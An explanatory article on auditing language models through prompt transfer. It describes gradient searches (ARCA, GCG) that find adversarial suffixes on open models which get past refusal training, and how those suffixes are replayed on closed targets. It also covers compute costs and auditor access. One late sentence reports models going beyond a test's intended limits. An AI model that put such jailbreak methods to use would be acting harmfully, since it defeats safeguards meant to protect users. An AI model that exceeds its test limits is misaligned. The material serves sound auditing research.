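# Auditing by prompt transfer when a model's weights are unavailable or too costly to search

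## What it means to audit one model with prompts found on another

Auditing by prompt transfer means looking for faults in one language model by searching a different one. The auditor picks a model that is easier to examine, searches it for inputs that make it misbehave, and then tries those inputs on the target model to see whether it misbehaves too. Auditors use this method when they cannot access the target model's weights, or when searching it directly would take more computing than they can pay for.

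A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same output. Chat products usually pick partly at random, so their answers vary from one try to the next.

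The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns a prompt into those probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term open-weight for models whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can also compute gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how much a small change in each part of a calculation would raise or lower some score. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training. An auditor can instead use them to estimate which changes to a prompt would make a bad output more likely. An auditor who has the weights and can compute gradients has white-box access. One who sees only outputs has black-box access, and one who sees something in between, such as outputs and token probabilities, has grey-box access.

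Developers also train most chat models to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones (refusal training). Much of the research on transfer is about prompts that get around this training.

### Source, target and two kinds of reuse

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a search for pairs of a prompt and an output that meet a chosen criterion, where the model actually produces that output from that prompt. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of a formal review against some standard. The target model is the one the auditor wants to learn about. Direct optimisation means searching for failure prompts by computing on the target itself, usually with gradients. The alternative is to search a source model, also called a surrogate, proxy or substitute. Prompt transfer occurs when a prompt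 found on the source produces the same kind of failure on the target.

Let L₀ be the system on which someone constructs an attack and L the system under test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack direct if L₀ = L and a transfer attack if L₀ ≠ L. MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the same routine from the attacker's side. An adversary searches proxy models to which they have full access, then tries the results on the target. The entry requires the proxies to be "close enough" to the target, and most of the difficulty is in determining how close that is and in what respect.

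"Transfer" can refer to different requests as well as different models, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Many searches produce an optimised token string, a short and often unreadable sequence that the auditor appends to a request. Such a string may work on many requests to the same model, which Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call intra-model transfer in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, or it may work on a different model, which they call inter-model transfer. They found that some strings failed on the request they were optimised for but still worked on other requests to the same model.

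A string that works on many requests may not work on other models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that strings optimised on certain weakly protected models mostly worked on new requests but transferred inconsistently between models. Researchers have used "universal" for both kinds of transfer, so readers need to check which kind a report means. Only transfer between models helps an auditor who cannot search the target.

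### The procedure in five steps

The auditor begins by specifying the failure, precisely enough for a program to check. Suppose the worry is that a model will continue French text in English, which is no use to a French reader. Jones and colleagues turned this into a score for any prompt x and output o:

φ(x, o) = French(x) + English(o)

Both terms come from a language identifier, a small model that estimates how likely a text is to be in each of 176 languages. A pair counted as a success if the prompt's tokens averaged above 0.5 for French, the output's tokens averaged above 0.5 for English, and the model produced exactly o from x under greedy decoding.

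The auditor next chooses a source model whose weights are available and which the auditor has the resources to search. For the French task, Jones and colleagues used the 762-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Auditors can now use much more capable models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models trail the proprietary frontier by only several months. But that comparison is about capability, and two equally capable models may fail on different inputs.

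Then the auditor searches the source model. The algorithm starts from random tokens and keeps swapping them for others that raise the score. One of the prompts it returned was "lieu latitude faire", roughly "place latitude do", which GPT-2 continued with "to the people". The French is poor, and Jones and colleagues acknowledged that some of their prompts were ungrammatical or lacked spaces. Reading the results before going further is useful because a search will exploit any weakness in the score. The same team considered using a neural network to measure toxicity when searching for toxic outputs, but the optimiser returned harmless text that the network wrongly rated as toxic, so they switched to a cruder word-by-word measure.

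The fourth step is to replay the prompt on the target. Jones and colleagues replayed other prompts on a larger model, not the French ones, so the example is hypothetical from here on. The auditor pastes "lieu latitude faire" into the target and records the output. This requires no weights or gradients, but it does require some care with the settings, since the target may be a whole product with a hidden system prompt and filters on inputs and outputs. Meade and colleagues said little about proprietary models for that reason, and because a company might have patched its model against known strings without telling anyone.

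Last, the auditor scores each response as a hit or a miss. A response is a hit if it shows the same kind of failure, even if the wording differs. The English continuations "of the city" and "to the people" are both hits, while a French continuation is a miss. A chat assistant might reply in English that the words do not form a sentence and ask what the user meant. That is a hit by the rule above, though it is a fairly sensible response to three stray words. The rule suited GPT-2, which only continues text, but a definition of failure does not always suit a new target. For a chat assistant, the auditor would have to rewrite the rule, perhaps by requiring prompts in fluent French.

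### Counting hits against a baseline

The usual summary number is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a prompt produces the undesired behaviour. If an auditor appends one optimised token string to 100 ordinary French sentences and the target continues 30 of them in English, the attack success rate is 30%. The gain over baseline is this rate minus the rate without the string. If the target continues 12 of the same sentences in English without the string, the gain is 18 percentage points. If another target continues 30 in English with the string and 29 without it, the attack success rate is again 30%, but the gain is one point, so the string had almost no effect.

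Meade and colleagues report gains for this reason, but they set negative values to zero. This is harmless for a single string but biases an average upwards. If one string adds six points and another removes six, the true mean gain is zero, but their method gives three.

Baseline compliance rates can be high. Chouldechova and colleagues revisited an earlier comparison of attacks that used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and the models in it had complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Some of the requests were for things like tips on adult dating apps. An auditor who replayed strings on that set and reported only the raw compliance rate would credit the strings with a lot of compliance that the plain requests would get without them.

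A freestanding prompt such as "lieu latitude faire" has no "without" condition, because removing it leaves no request. The auditor can instead compare such prompts with a control group, for example the same number of random strings of French words. If the target also answers a third of those in English, the prompts found on GPT-2 work no better than random ones. The rate for freestanding prompts is a share of prompts, while the rate for an appended string is a share of requests, so the two are not directly comparable.

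The number of tries matters just as much. If a request has probability p of producing a failure on one random try, the chance of at least one failure in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This chance is 98% when p = 0.01 and K = 392, a number of tries that Chouldechova and colleagues took from a published experiment. They also sampled 50 answers to each plain request, with no attack, from Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight Meta model with a reputation for being hard to break, at a highly random setting. Their automatic judge marked at least one answer as a failure for 83% of the requests. Comparing a baseline of one try with a replay of fifty is therefore unfair, and both arms need the same K and the same decoding settings.

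The judge, the person or program that labels each response, also introduces error. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the judge catches a fraction TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of harmless outputs, a true failure rate α appears, on average, as TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). If TPR and FPR are the same with and without the string, the observed gain is therefore the true gain multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With TPR at 0.9 and FPR at 0.1, true rates of 30% and 12% appear as 34% and 19.6%, so an 18-point gain shrinks to 14.4 points. This error is tolerable because it makes the auditor too cautious. It is worse if the string changes how often the judge errs. Unreadable strings may draw rambling, invented answers that automatic judges mistake for compliance, in which case part of the observed gain comes from judging errors.

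### An older finding about images

Transfer between models was known before chat models existed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed tiny changes to pictures that made an image classifier mislabel them, then tested the altered pictures on other classifiers. In one test with two simple classifiers of handwritten digits, the second misclassified 87.1% of the pictures altered to fool the first, compared with 5.0% of pictures altered with random noise of about the same size.

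Transfer was much weaker between other pairs of models in the same experiment. Pictures altered against one small neural network caused 6.6% errors on a slightly larger one. Pictures altered against the larger network caused 20.3% errors on the smaller one, where moderate noise caused none. Another classifier got 21.1% of the altered pictures wrong, but it already got 21.2% of its unaltered training pictures wrong, so this result gives no evidence of transfer.

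Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, turned the effect into a practical attack. They sent 800 queries to image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a simple substitute to imitate the answers, and altered pictures to fool the substitute. Amazon's classifier then mislabelled 96.19% of the altered pictures and Google's 88.94%. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, wrote that an attacker who trains a model independently of the target relies somewhat on luck, and that training it to mimic the target improves the odds. Jones and colleagues used GPT-2 without training it to mimic the target, which is closer to relying on luck.

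The image results make transfer between language models plausible but don't establish how common it is. An image classifier chooses from a short list of labels, and an attacker succeeds with almost any wrong one, whereas an auditor of a language model wants one particular kind of output among an enormous number of possible outputs.

### The claim of 2023

Jones and colleagues wrote that prompt transfer is "critical in settings when model access is restricted", and also when direct optimisation is computationally intractable. The claim rests on four premises:

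1. Some auditors lack access to the weights of the model they want to test.
2. Some searches cost too much even for people who have the weights.
3. Models share failures, in the sense that the same prompts set them off.
4. Replaying prompts is cheap.

An auditor has a reason to look for a source model if the target model's weights are unavailable or if searching the target would take too many resources. In both cases, the two models must fail on some of the same prompts, and replaying prompts on the target must take few resources.

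Some auditors clearly lack access to the target's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that favour closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face among those that favour open ones. Whether a search is too costly depends on the model's size and the search method. An auditor who cannot afford to search the target needs a source model that is cheaper to search, usually a smaller one, while an auditor who lacks only the target's weights can use a source as large as the budget allows.

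The main doubt is whether the two models fail on the same prompts. Both might drift from French into English, but on entirely different prompts, and then the prompts found on one would not expose the habit in the other. In a small test by Jones and colleagues, about a fifth of 100 prompts found on GPT-2 also drew toxic text from GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model. Neither model had the refusal training that is now standard. Meade and colleagues got uneven results with models that mostly did decline harmful requests.

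Replay takes little compute, since it only means running the target on some short prompts. Labelling the responses can take more work. A hundred prompts with fifty tries each produce 5,000 responses, and a person or an automated grader has to judge them all.

Even if all four premises hold, they show that transfer is useful, whereas "critical" implies that the auditor has no other good way to audit the target. That was a reasonable thing to think in 2023, and Jones and colleagues listed auditing through an API alone, using only the target's responses, among the problems they had left unsolved. If an auditor can improve prompts by querying the target repeatedly, the case for transfer depends on how many failures each method finds for the same money.

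## How direct optimisation works and when it costs too much

Direct optimisation tests candidate prompts on the target model itself, searching for ones that score highly as failures. The computing this takes depends on the model's size, the number of prompts the algorithm tries, and the amount of text the model processes for each one.

### ARCA, step by step

Jones and colleagues named their algorithm ARCA, for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent. It has to raise the audit score φ(x, o) while meeting the condition that the model really produces output o from prompt x. That condition is a plain yes or no, so a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. ARCA replaces it with something graded and maximises

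φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

Here p(o | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole output after the prompt, and λ sets how much this counts relative to the audit score. If p(o | x) is above one half, greedy decoding will produce o, because every token in o must be the most probable one at its position. In practice, Jones and colleagues often got o from greedy decoding at much lower probabilities too.

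ARCA changes the output as well as the prompt. This helps when the auditor is looking for any output of a certain kind, such as a toxic one, rather than a specific string. The search can move the output towards text the model is likely to produce while moving the prompt towards one that elicits it.

Each update changes one token and holds the others fixed. Testing every possible replacement would take 50,257 runs of GPT-2, one for each token in its vocabulary, so ARCA first estimates which tokens are likely to do best. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient shows how the objective responds to small changes in those numbers. Multiplying a token's embedding by the gradient gives a rough score for that token, and a single matrix multiplication does this for the whole vocabulary. The estimate gets less accurate further from the point where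 the gradient is computed, so ARCA averages the gradients at 32 random tokens. It then calculates the objective exactly for the 32 highest-scoring tokens, keeps the best one, and moves to the next position. It goes through the prompt and output up to 50 times, stopping early if it finds a pair that meets the criterion. The number 32 was chosen because it was the most that would reliably fit in the GPU's memory, not for any theoretical reason.

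For an output token, the gradient of the log-probability captures how the token affects the tokens after it, but not how likely the model was to write the token itself. The gradient is therefore zero for the last output token. ARCA calculates the missing part exactly from one ordinary run of the model, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

The parts of the algorithm need different kinds of access:

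| Quantity | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Audit score φ(x, o) | Only the text of the prompt and output |
| Whether the model produces o from x | The model's outputs |
| log p(o \| x), including the exact check of 32 candidates | Token probabilities for an output the auditor supplies |
| Ranking of the whole vocabulary | Weights and gradients |

So only the ranking strictly requires white-box access, but the ranking is what makes the search affordable. Computing a gradient takes about three times as much work as a plain run. One ARCA update therefore costs the equivalent of roughly 130 runs, against 50,257 for trying every token. (Some methods skip the gradient and improve prompts by querying the target.)

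### How well it worked on small models

The main test was to find a prompt that makes a model produce a given toxic output. Jones and colleagues used online comments of one, two or three tokens that at least half of the human annotators had judged toxic. On a single GPU, ARCA took an average of 1.9 seconds to return a correct prompt for one-token outputs, 9.2 seconds for two tokens and 11.5 seconds for three. No run lasted more than a minute. These averages come from experiments on GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights.

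Among the three-token GPT-2 outputs for which at least one run of any of the three methods found a prompt, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that ranks tokens with a single gradient, succeeded 29% of the time. GBDA, which optimises a smooth mixture of tokens instead of choosing between them, succeeded 4% of the time. Over all 592 three-token outputs, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of the outputs for which no prompt was found may have no prompt of the permitted length, while others may have prompts that all three methods missed, and the experiment cannot distinguish these cases.

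ARCA's advantage was larger when the search could choose its own output. In a search for harmless-looking prompts with toxic continuations, ARCA reliably met the criterion and AutoPrompt never did. AutoPrompt lacks the correction for output tokens, so it had little to guide its choice of output, which was about half of the problem.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most later work uses a different algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed to get past refusal training. GCG leaves the request alone and optimises a string appended to it. Its objective is to minimise

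−log p(t | request + string)

where t is a fixed opening in which the model agrees to the request. The objective says nothing about the rest of the answer. Zou and colleagues relied on the tendency of a model that has started to comply to carry on complying.

GCG's loop resembles ARCA's. The algorithm uses a gradient to find promising single-token changes, tests a random sample of them exactly, and starts the next step from the best one. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and considers changes only there, whereas GCG considers every position in the string at once. This small difference raised the success rate on one test from 25% to 88%.

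The objective covers only the opening of the answer, so a search can score very well on it without producing the failure the auditor is looking for. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tracked the answers during GCG runs and found that optimisation made refusals rarer but hardly changed how harmful the other answers were. The auditor still needs a judge to read what comes after the opening.

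### What "intractable" can mean

Jones and colleagues recommended prompt transfer for cases where direct optimisation is "computationally intractable", but they did not say what they meant by "intractable". The word could refer to three different situations, and transfer helps in only one of them.

An auditor may be unable to try every prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 1.3 × 10^14 prompts of three tokens. A GPU that does 1.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 200 years to run them all through the model with a two-token output each. A thousand GPUs would need about ten weeks, so exhaustive search is possible for very short prompts, though it takes a lot of hardware. There are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, too many to run on any amount of hardware. Finding failures doesn't require exhaustive search, since ARCA finds them in seconds. Being unable to search exhaustively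 matters when the auditor wants to show that there are no failures. Jones and colleagues listed as an open problem how to certify that a model lacks a failure, which takes more than showing that optimisers did not find one.

Another possibility is that a guided search such as ARCA or GCG would work but costs more than the auditor can pay. This is when a cheaper source model helps.

The failure may also be one that no feasible search would find, either because the gradient gives no useful direction or because the auditor can't express the failure as a score. *OverThink* (2025) gives an example of the second problem, with inputs that make a model reason for far too long before giving a normal answer. Gradient methods need a target text whose probability they can raise, and overlong reasoning doesn't correspond to any particular text. Searching on a source model instead doesn't solve this, since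 that search also needs a score.

When a search fails, it can be hard to tell whether more time or a different algorithm would have worked, or whether no effective string exists. Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on several models that had learned from human or AI preferences to refuse harmful requests, and stopped each search after 24 hours. For the 13-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, two of the three resulting strings drew no harmful answers, even on the requests used in the search.

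### The price of a guided search

A rough calculation shows how the compute needed for a GCG-style search grows. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token. Most small models use all their weights for every token, but many large models use only a fraction of them.

Suppose each step tests 512 candidates, each candidate is 100 tokens long including the request, and the search runs for 500 steps. The numbers of candidates and steps are the ones Zou and colleagues used, while the length is a guess at a typical case. The total is

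512 × 100 × 500 × 2N ≈ 5 × 10^7 N operations

Each step needs only one gradient, which adds less than 1% to the computation. The table below gives the GPU time at 1.5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half the rated peak of an Nvidia A100. Its last column covers, for example, 100 requests for each of 20 behaviours on five versions of a model.

| Active weights | One request | 100 requests | 10,000 searches |
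|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 40 minutes | 66 hours | 6,600 hours |
| 70 billion | 6.6 hours | 660 hours | 66,000 hours |
| 1 trillion | 95 hours | 9,500 hours | 950,000 hours |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 10,000 searches would cost about $13,000 for the smallest model and $1.9 million for the largest. All of these inputs are illustrative, and the cost is proportional to the number of steps and to the number of candidates.

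GPU-hours also don't measure how much memory the search needs. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fills 25 A100s with 80 GB each before the search begins. An auditor with a single GPU therefore cannot do the 95 GPU-hours of work by running it for 95 hours.

Testing every candidate string on 25 requests makes each search step take 25 times as long as testing it on one, so a full search on the 7-billion-weight model takes about 17 hours. Searching for one string that works on many requests therefore saves time only if the string also works on requests that were not part of the search.

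### Measured costs

Published figures for small models roughly agree with this. In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), running a separate GCG search for each of 100 requests took 18 to 24 A100-hours on each of three models, or 11 to 14 minutes per request. Generating and judging answers took only about 12.5 of the roughly 450 hours used for the main experiments.

Beyer and colleagues measured the work differently and found that one GCG step took as much compute as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens each, a little under half of what the calculation assumes. They accounted for the compute saved by reusing work on the unchanged part of a prompt, which the calculation ignores. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote search algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones. Each search could use up to 10^17 operations for an 8-billion-weight model and 10^18 for a 70-billion-weight one, about a quarter of what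 the formula gives.

Compute time grows quickly when a study varies its settings. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025), one round of token searches across all the models took 148 hours on A100 machines. The study covered six prompt configurations and three string lengths, so it needed 18 rounds, or 2,664 hours.

The formula also assumes that a larger model needs no more steps than a small one, which is probably too optimistic. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how many operations GCG needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. GCG needed 20 times as many operations on the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-weight version, though the larger model is only 14 times the size. The larger model was also more resistant. GCG's success rate after ten steps was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the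 larger. Even these very short searches took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, depending on the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tried to save compute by searching the smallest model and replaying the strings on an 8-billion-weight one, which succeeded on 15% of requests.

The same experiments suggest that gradient search is often a poor use of computing. Simple rewriting templates, such as asking the model to play a role, succeeded on 94% of requests to the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. They reached the halfway mark with about one-eighteenth of the computing that GCG needed. Repeated sampling also takes far less computing than gradient search. On Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues got at least one harmful answer for 46% of requests by sampling 50 answers without adding a string. Sampling a single answer after 250 steps of GCG gave 37% and took over 400 times as much computing. Combining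 the 250 steps with 50 answers gave 79%, so the search found failures that sampling alone had missed. But an auditor who runs the search before trying templates and repeated sampling will use a lot of computing on failures that those methods could have found with much less.

Researchers are also trying to reduce the computation each step needs. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) predicts the gradient from the model's internal state instead of computing it exactly, with similar success rates. This can save very little in a search with 512 candidates per step, because nearly all the computation goes into testing them. It would matter more for searches that test only a few candidates. The auditor still needs access to the model's internals in both cases.

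### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but the calculation assumes that GCG only has to score a short opening, which keeps the compute per candidate low. If the failure appears in the final answer, the search has to process the reasoning too. Adding 3,000 tokens to each 100-token candidate multiplies the compute by 31. A search on the 7-billion-weight model then takes about 21 GPU-hours instead of 40 minutes, and one on the trillion-weight model takes about 2,900 GPU-hours. These figures assume that the search scores a reasoning text fixed in advance. Generating new reasoning for every candidate would be slower, because the model has to write it one token at a time.

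Researchers have already run into this limit on fairly small models. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used gradients to find strings that prolong a model's reasoning, but had to restrict the target texts to 3,000 tokens because of limited compute. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a search for an input that keeps a model from finishing. Measuring full output length during the search took too much compute, so the researchers optimised a proxy that needed less and measured length afterwards. This is sensible, but it brings back the problem that a search can find inputs that score well without causing the failure.

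Reasoning may also make failures rarer, in which case a search needs more steps as well as more computing per step. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks on two OpenAI reasoning models succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer. In many cases the success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, saw a similar benefit in smaller open models, but found that longer reasoning made the models less robust when the intermediate reasoning was accessible. An auditor with the weights can read all of the reasoning, so longer reasoning may give the search more chances to find failures that appear there.

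### Why the developer's budget doesn't settle it

The developers of a trillion-weight model have its weights and can easily afford 95 GPU-hours, so they can't plausibly call a single search intractable. Training takes about 6N operations per token, 2N to run the model and 4N to compute the gradients. A search that takes 5 × 10^7 N operations therefore uses as much compute as training the same model on about 8.5 million tokens, whatever its size. If the developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens (again an illustrative figure), one search takes less than a two-millionth of the compute used for training.

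Outsiders have no training budget to draw on. At the same assumed price, searching 100 requests for one behaviour on one version of an openly released trillion-weight model would cost about $19,000 and require a cluster. Meade and colleagues judged that even their own searches, on models of at most 13 billion weights, used more computing than an average attacker has.

The developer's difficulty is the number of searches it has to run. If it set aside 1% of its training compute for direct optimisation, a generous share, it could run about 23,000 searches. At 100 requests per behaviour, that is enough to examine 23 behaviours on each of ten versions of the model. The developer may want to test more versions than that to cover several stages of training and several system prompts, and its list of worrying behaviours could easily run to hundreds. If each candidate also carries 3,000 tokens of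 reasoning, the same compute is enough for only seven audits, each covering one behaviour on one version.

The developer therefore has to choose what to search. It could rank behaviours by how bad they would be, try templates and sampling first, and use gradient search only where those methods find nothing. It could also search one version thoroughly and replay the prompts on the others, which is prompt transfer by someone who has all the weights. Replaying prompts would save most of the money but miss any failure that appeared only in the later versions.

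## Who lacks access to the weights and what they can still test

Companies that keep a model's weights private can search the model as much as they can afford to, but most other people can only test it from outside. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access to the leading models through an API (a software interface for sending prompts and receiving answers), and even that is at the developer's discretion. These limits apply to university researchers, companies that build products on a model, and often the specialists developers invite to test a model before release.

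### What each level of access permits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add two levels to the usual scale of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any computation on the model, including gradients, without being able to copy the weights. Outside-the-box access gives an auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the model.

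| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, handwritten attacks, query-based search, prompt transfer |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | All of the above, plus searches guided by token probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of it | All of the above, plus gradient search, attacks on internal activations, study of the model's internal workings, fine-tuning |
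| White-box | The weights themselves | The same tests as de facto white-box |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Reviews of data and methods, but no queries unless the auditor also has one of the other levels |

Full white-box access therefore allows the same tests as de facto white-box access and adds only the ability to copy the weights, which is what developers most want to prevent.

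Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access differently. They count some fine-tuning as grey-box access. Their black-box category includes cases where a developer lets testers read the model's reasoning, switch off its safety filters or query a "helpful-only" version that has had no training to refuse. So two testers with "black-box access" may be testing quite different things. A helpful-only version can show the model's capabilities, but testers can't use it to find prompts that get past refusal training, because it has had none.

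A black-box auditor cannot run gradient search on the target, but can run it on a source model and try the resulting prompts on the target. For this reason, Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect versions of white-box ones. They noted in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then recent closed models, had been developed on open models. An auditor can also estimate gradients by querying the target with slightly different prompts, but this takes many queries to approximate what anyone with the weights could calculate directly.

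Black-box auditors can also use methods such as evolutionary search or training a second model to write attacks. Many of these methods produce prompts in ordinary language, whereas gradient search is better at finding unreadable strings. Casper and colleagues thought black-box search and human intuition were highly unlikely to find such strings, so an auditor who never uses a source model would probably miss the failures those strings trigger.

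### Why developers withhold weights

A developer that publishes weights can't take them back. Competitors can run the model and study how it works, and anyone can fine-tune it for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training. Giving the weights only to a few auditors is less drastic, but someone could still steal or leak their copies.

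Regulators also want companies to guard their weights. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, commits companies that sign it to encrypting unreleased weights and controlling who can access them. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights the public can already download.

Even token probabilities can give something away. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use them to work out details such as a model's size. The last step of a typical language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

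z = W h

The result z contains one score per token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives it 100,000 entries. But if d = 8,000, every possible z is a mixture of the same 8,000 columns of W. Someone who collected the full scores for slightly more than 8,000 varied prompts could find d by calculating how many independent directions those scores span. Log-probabilities work nearly as well, because they differ from the scores only by one constant per prompt. Knowing d reveals far less than the weights would, but developers may still want to keep it from competitors.

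### Computing on a model without copying it

The main reply to these worries is that auditors need to run computations on the weights but don't need to take copies. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. Contracts and non-disclosure agreements would cover what the auditors learn. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them. But they acknowledge that, without outside legal structures, it's unclear whether developers could make auditors follow the rules as reliably as employees do.

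A remote research interface would avoid the travel, but it's harder to design because other quantities it exposes can reveal the weights even if the weights are withheld. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be safe, while sharing the products of weights and internal activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. They suggest a process in which developers can object to particular requests and have someone rule on the dispute.

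GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, so the interface might be able to return just the shortlist instead of the gradients. With a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 100,000, the full gradient table has two million entries at each step. Returning only the shortlist would reveal less about the model and leave the search almost unchanged.

Casper and colleagues also describe a proposed flexible query API, in which the developer gives auditors complete access to a mock version of the model and its data. The auditors write and debug their tests on the mock version, then submit them to run on the real model.

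An auditor without access to the weights could write test code using a mock model, then submit it for the developer to run on the target. This looks a bit like prompt transfer, since the auditor works on a stand-in, but the test code carries over instead of the prompts. The code could run a gradient search on the target's real weights, so the mock and the target need not fail on the same inputs. The mock could even have random weights, as long as the code runs on it in the same way. The developer would have to check that the code doesn't leak the weights, the auditor would have to trust the developer to run it faithfully, and someone would have to pay for the search.

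All of this takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues say some of the privacy technology still needs to become more efficient on large computations. But a secure room requires no new technology. Casper and colleagues argue that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. Those incentives seem to explain the limited access at least as well as the technical difficulties do.

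### What invited testers receive

In its answer to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving early versions of its o3 model, as well as the final launch candidates, to outside assessors, including the US and UK government institutes and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that some testers got versions with fewer safeguards, and that several organisations could read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't list gradients or weights among the things it provided, so in the table's terms this is black-box access with some useful additions.

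The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. Its sample contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so a tester who gets a hit before launch may need written approval to publish it. One sample clause exempts noncommercial research on publicly released versions, which would let the tester rerun the prompt after launch and publish the new result.

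Having the weights isn't always enough to test a model. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method rather than repeat the experiment, reasoning that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat it.

Outside evaluators often have little time as well. Charnock and colleagues report that they had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even if those evaluators had been able to compute gradients, that would have been a short time for direct optimisation. At the earlier rates, searching 100 requests on a trillion-weight model would take about 57 GPUs running for the whole week. Prompt transfer helps because the auditor can search the source model before the week begins, then spend the week replaying prompts and checking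 answers.

Testers also need to know which configuration they have. OpenAI (2026) wrote in August that some outside cybersecurity evaluations deliberately use lower safeguards than the public version normally has. Two testing partners had reported incidents in which a model went beyond the test's intended limits. Such incidents give developers a reason to attach more conditions to access, even when testers never receive the weights.

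Developers can also decline to give any access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

### What governments ask for

Of the voluntary arrangements, the EU code contains the strongest written commitments. Signatories agree to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and raw token scores. They also agree to provide an adequate compute budget and enough time, which the code says is 20 business days for most evaluations. These terms would address both limited access and limited compute, the two problems that lead auditors to use prompt transfer.

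Charnock and colleagues interpret the words "as appropriate" in the code as allowing three standards of access, including black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, and white-box access for large jumps in capability. A company may also skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs who led the drafting expected its obligations on the most advanced models to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

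The European Commission itself has stronger powers. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including access beyond what the developer's own employees have. The access must suit the evaluation's purpose. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission has also obtained access by agreement, according to PPC Land (2026), which reported a June deal with Anthropic over the company's Mythos model.

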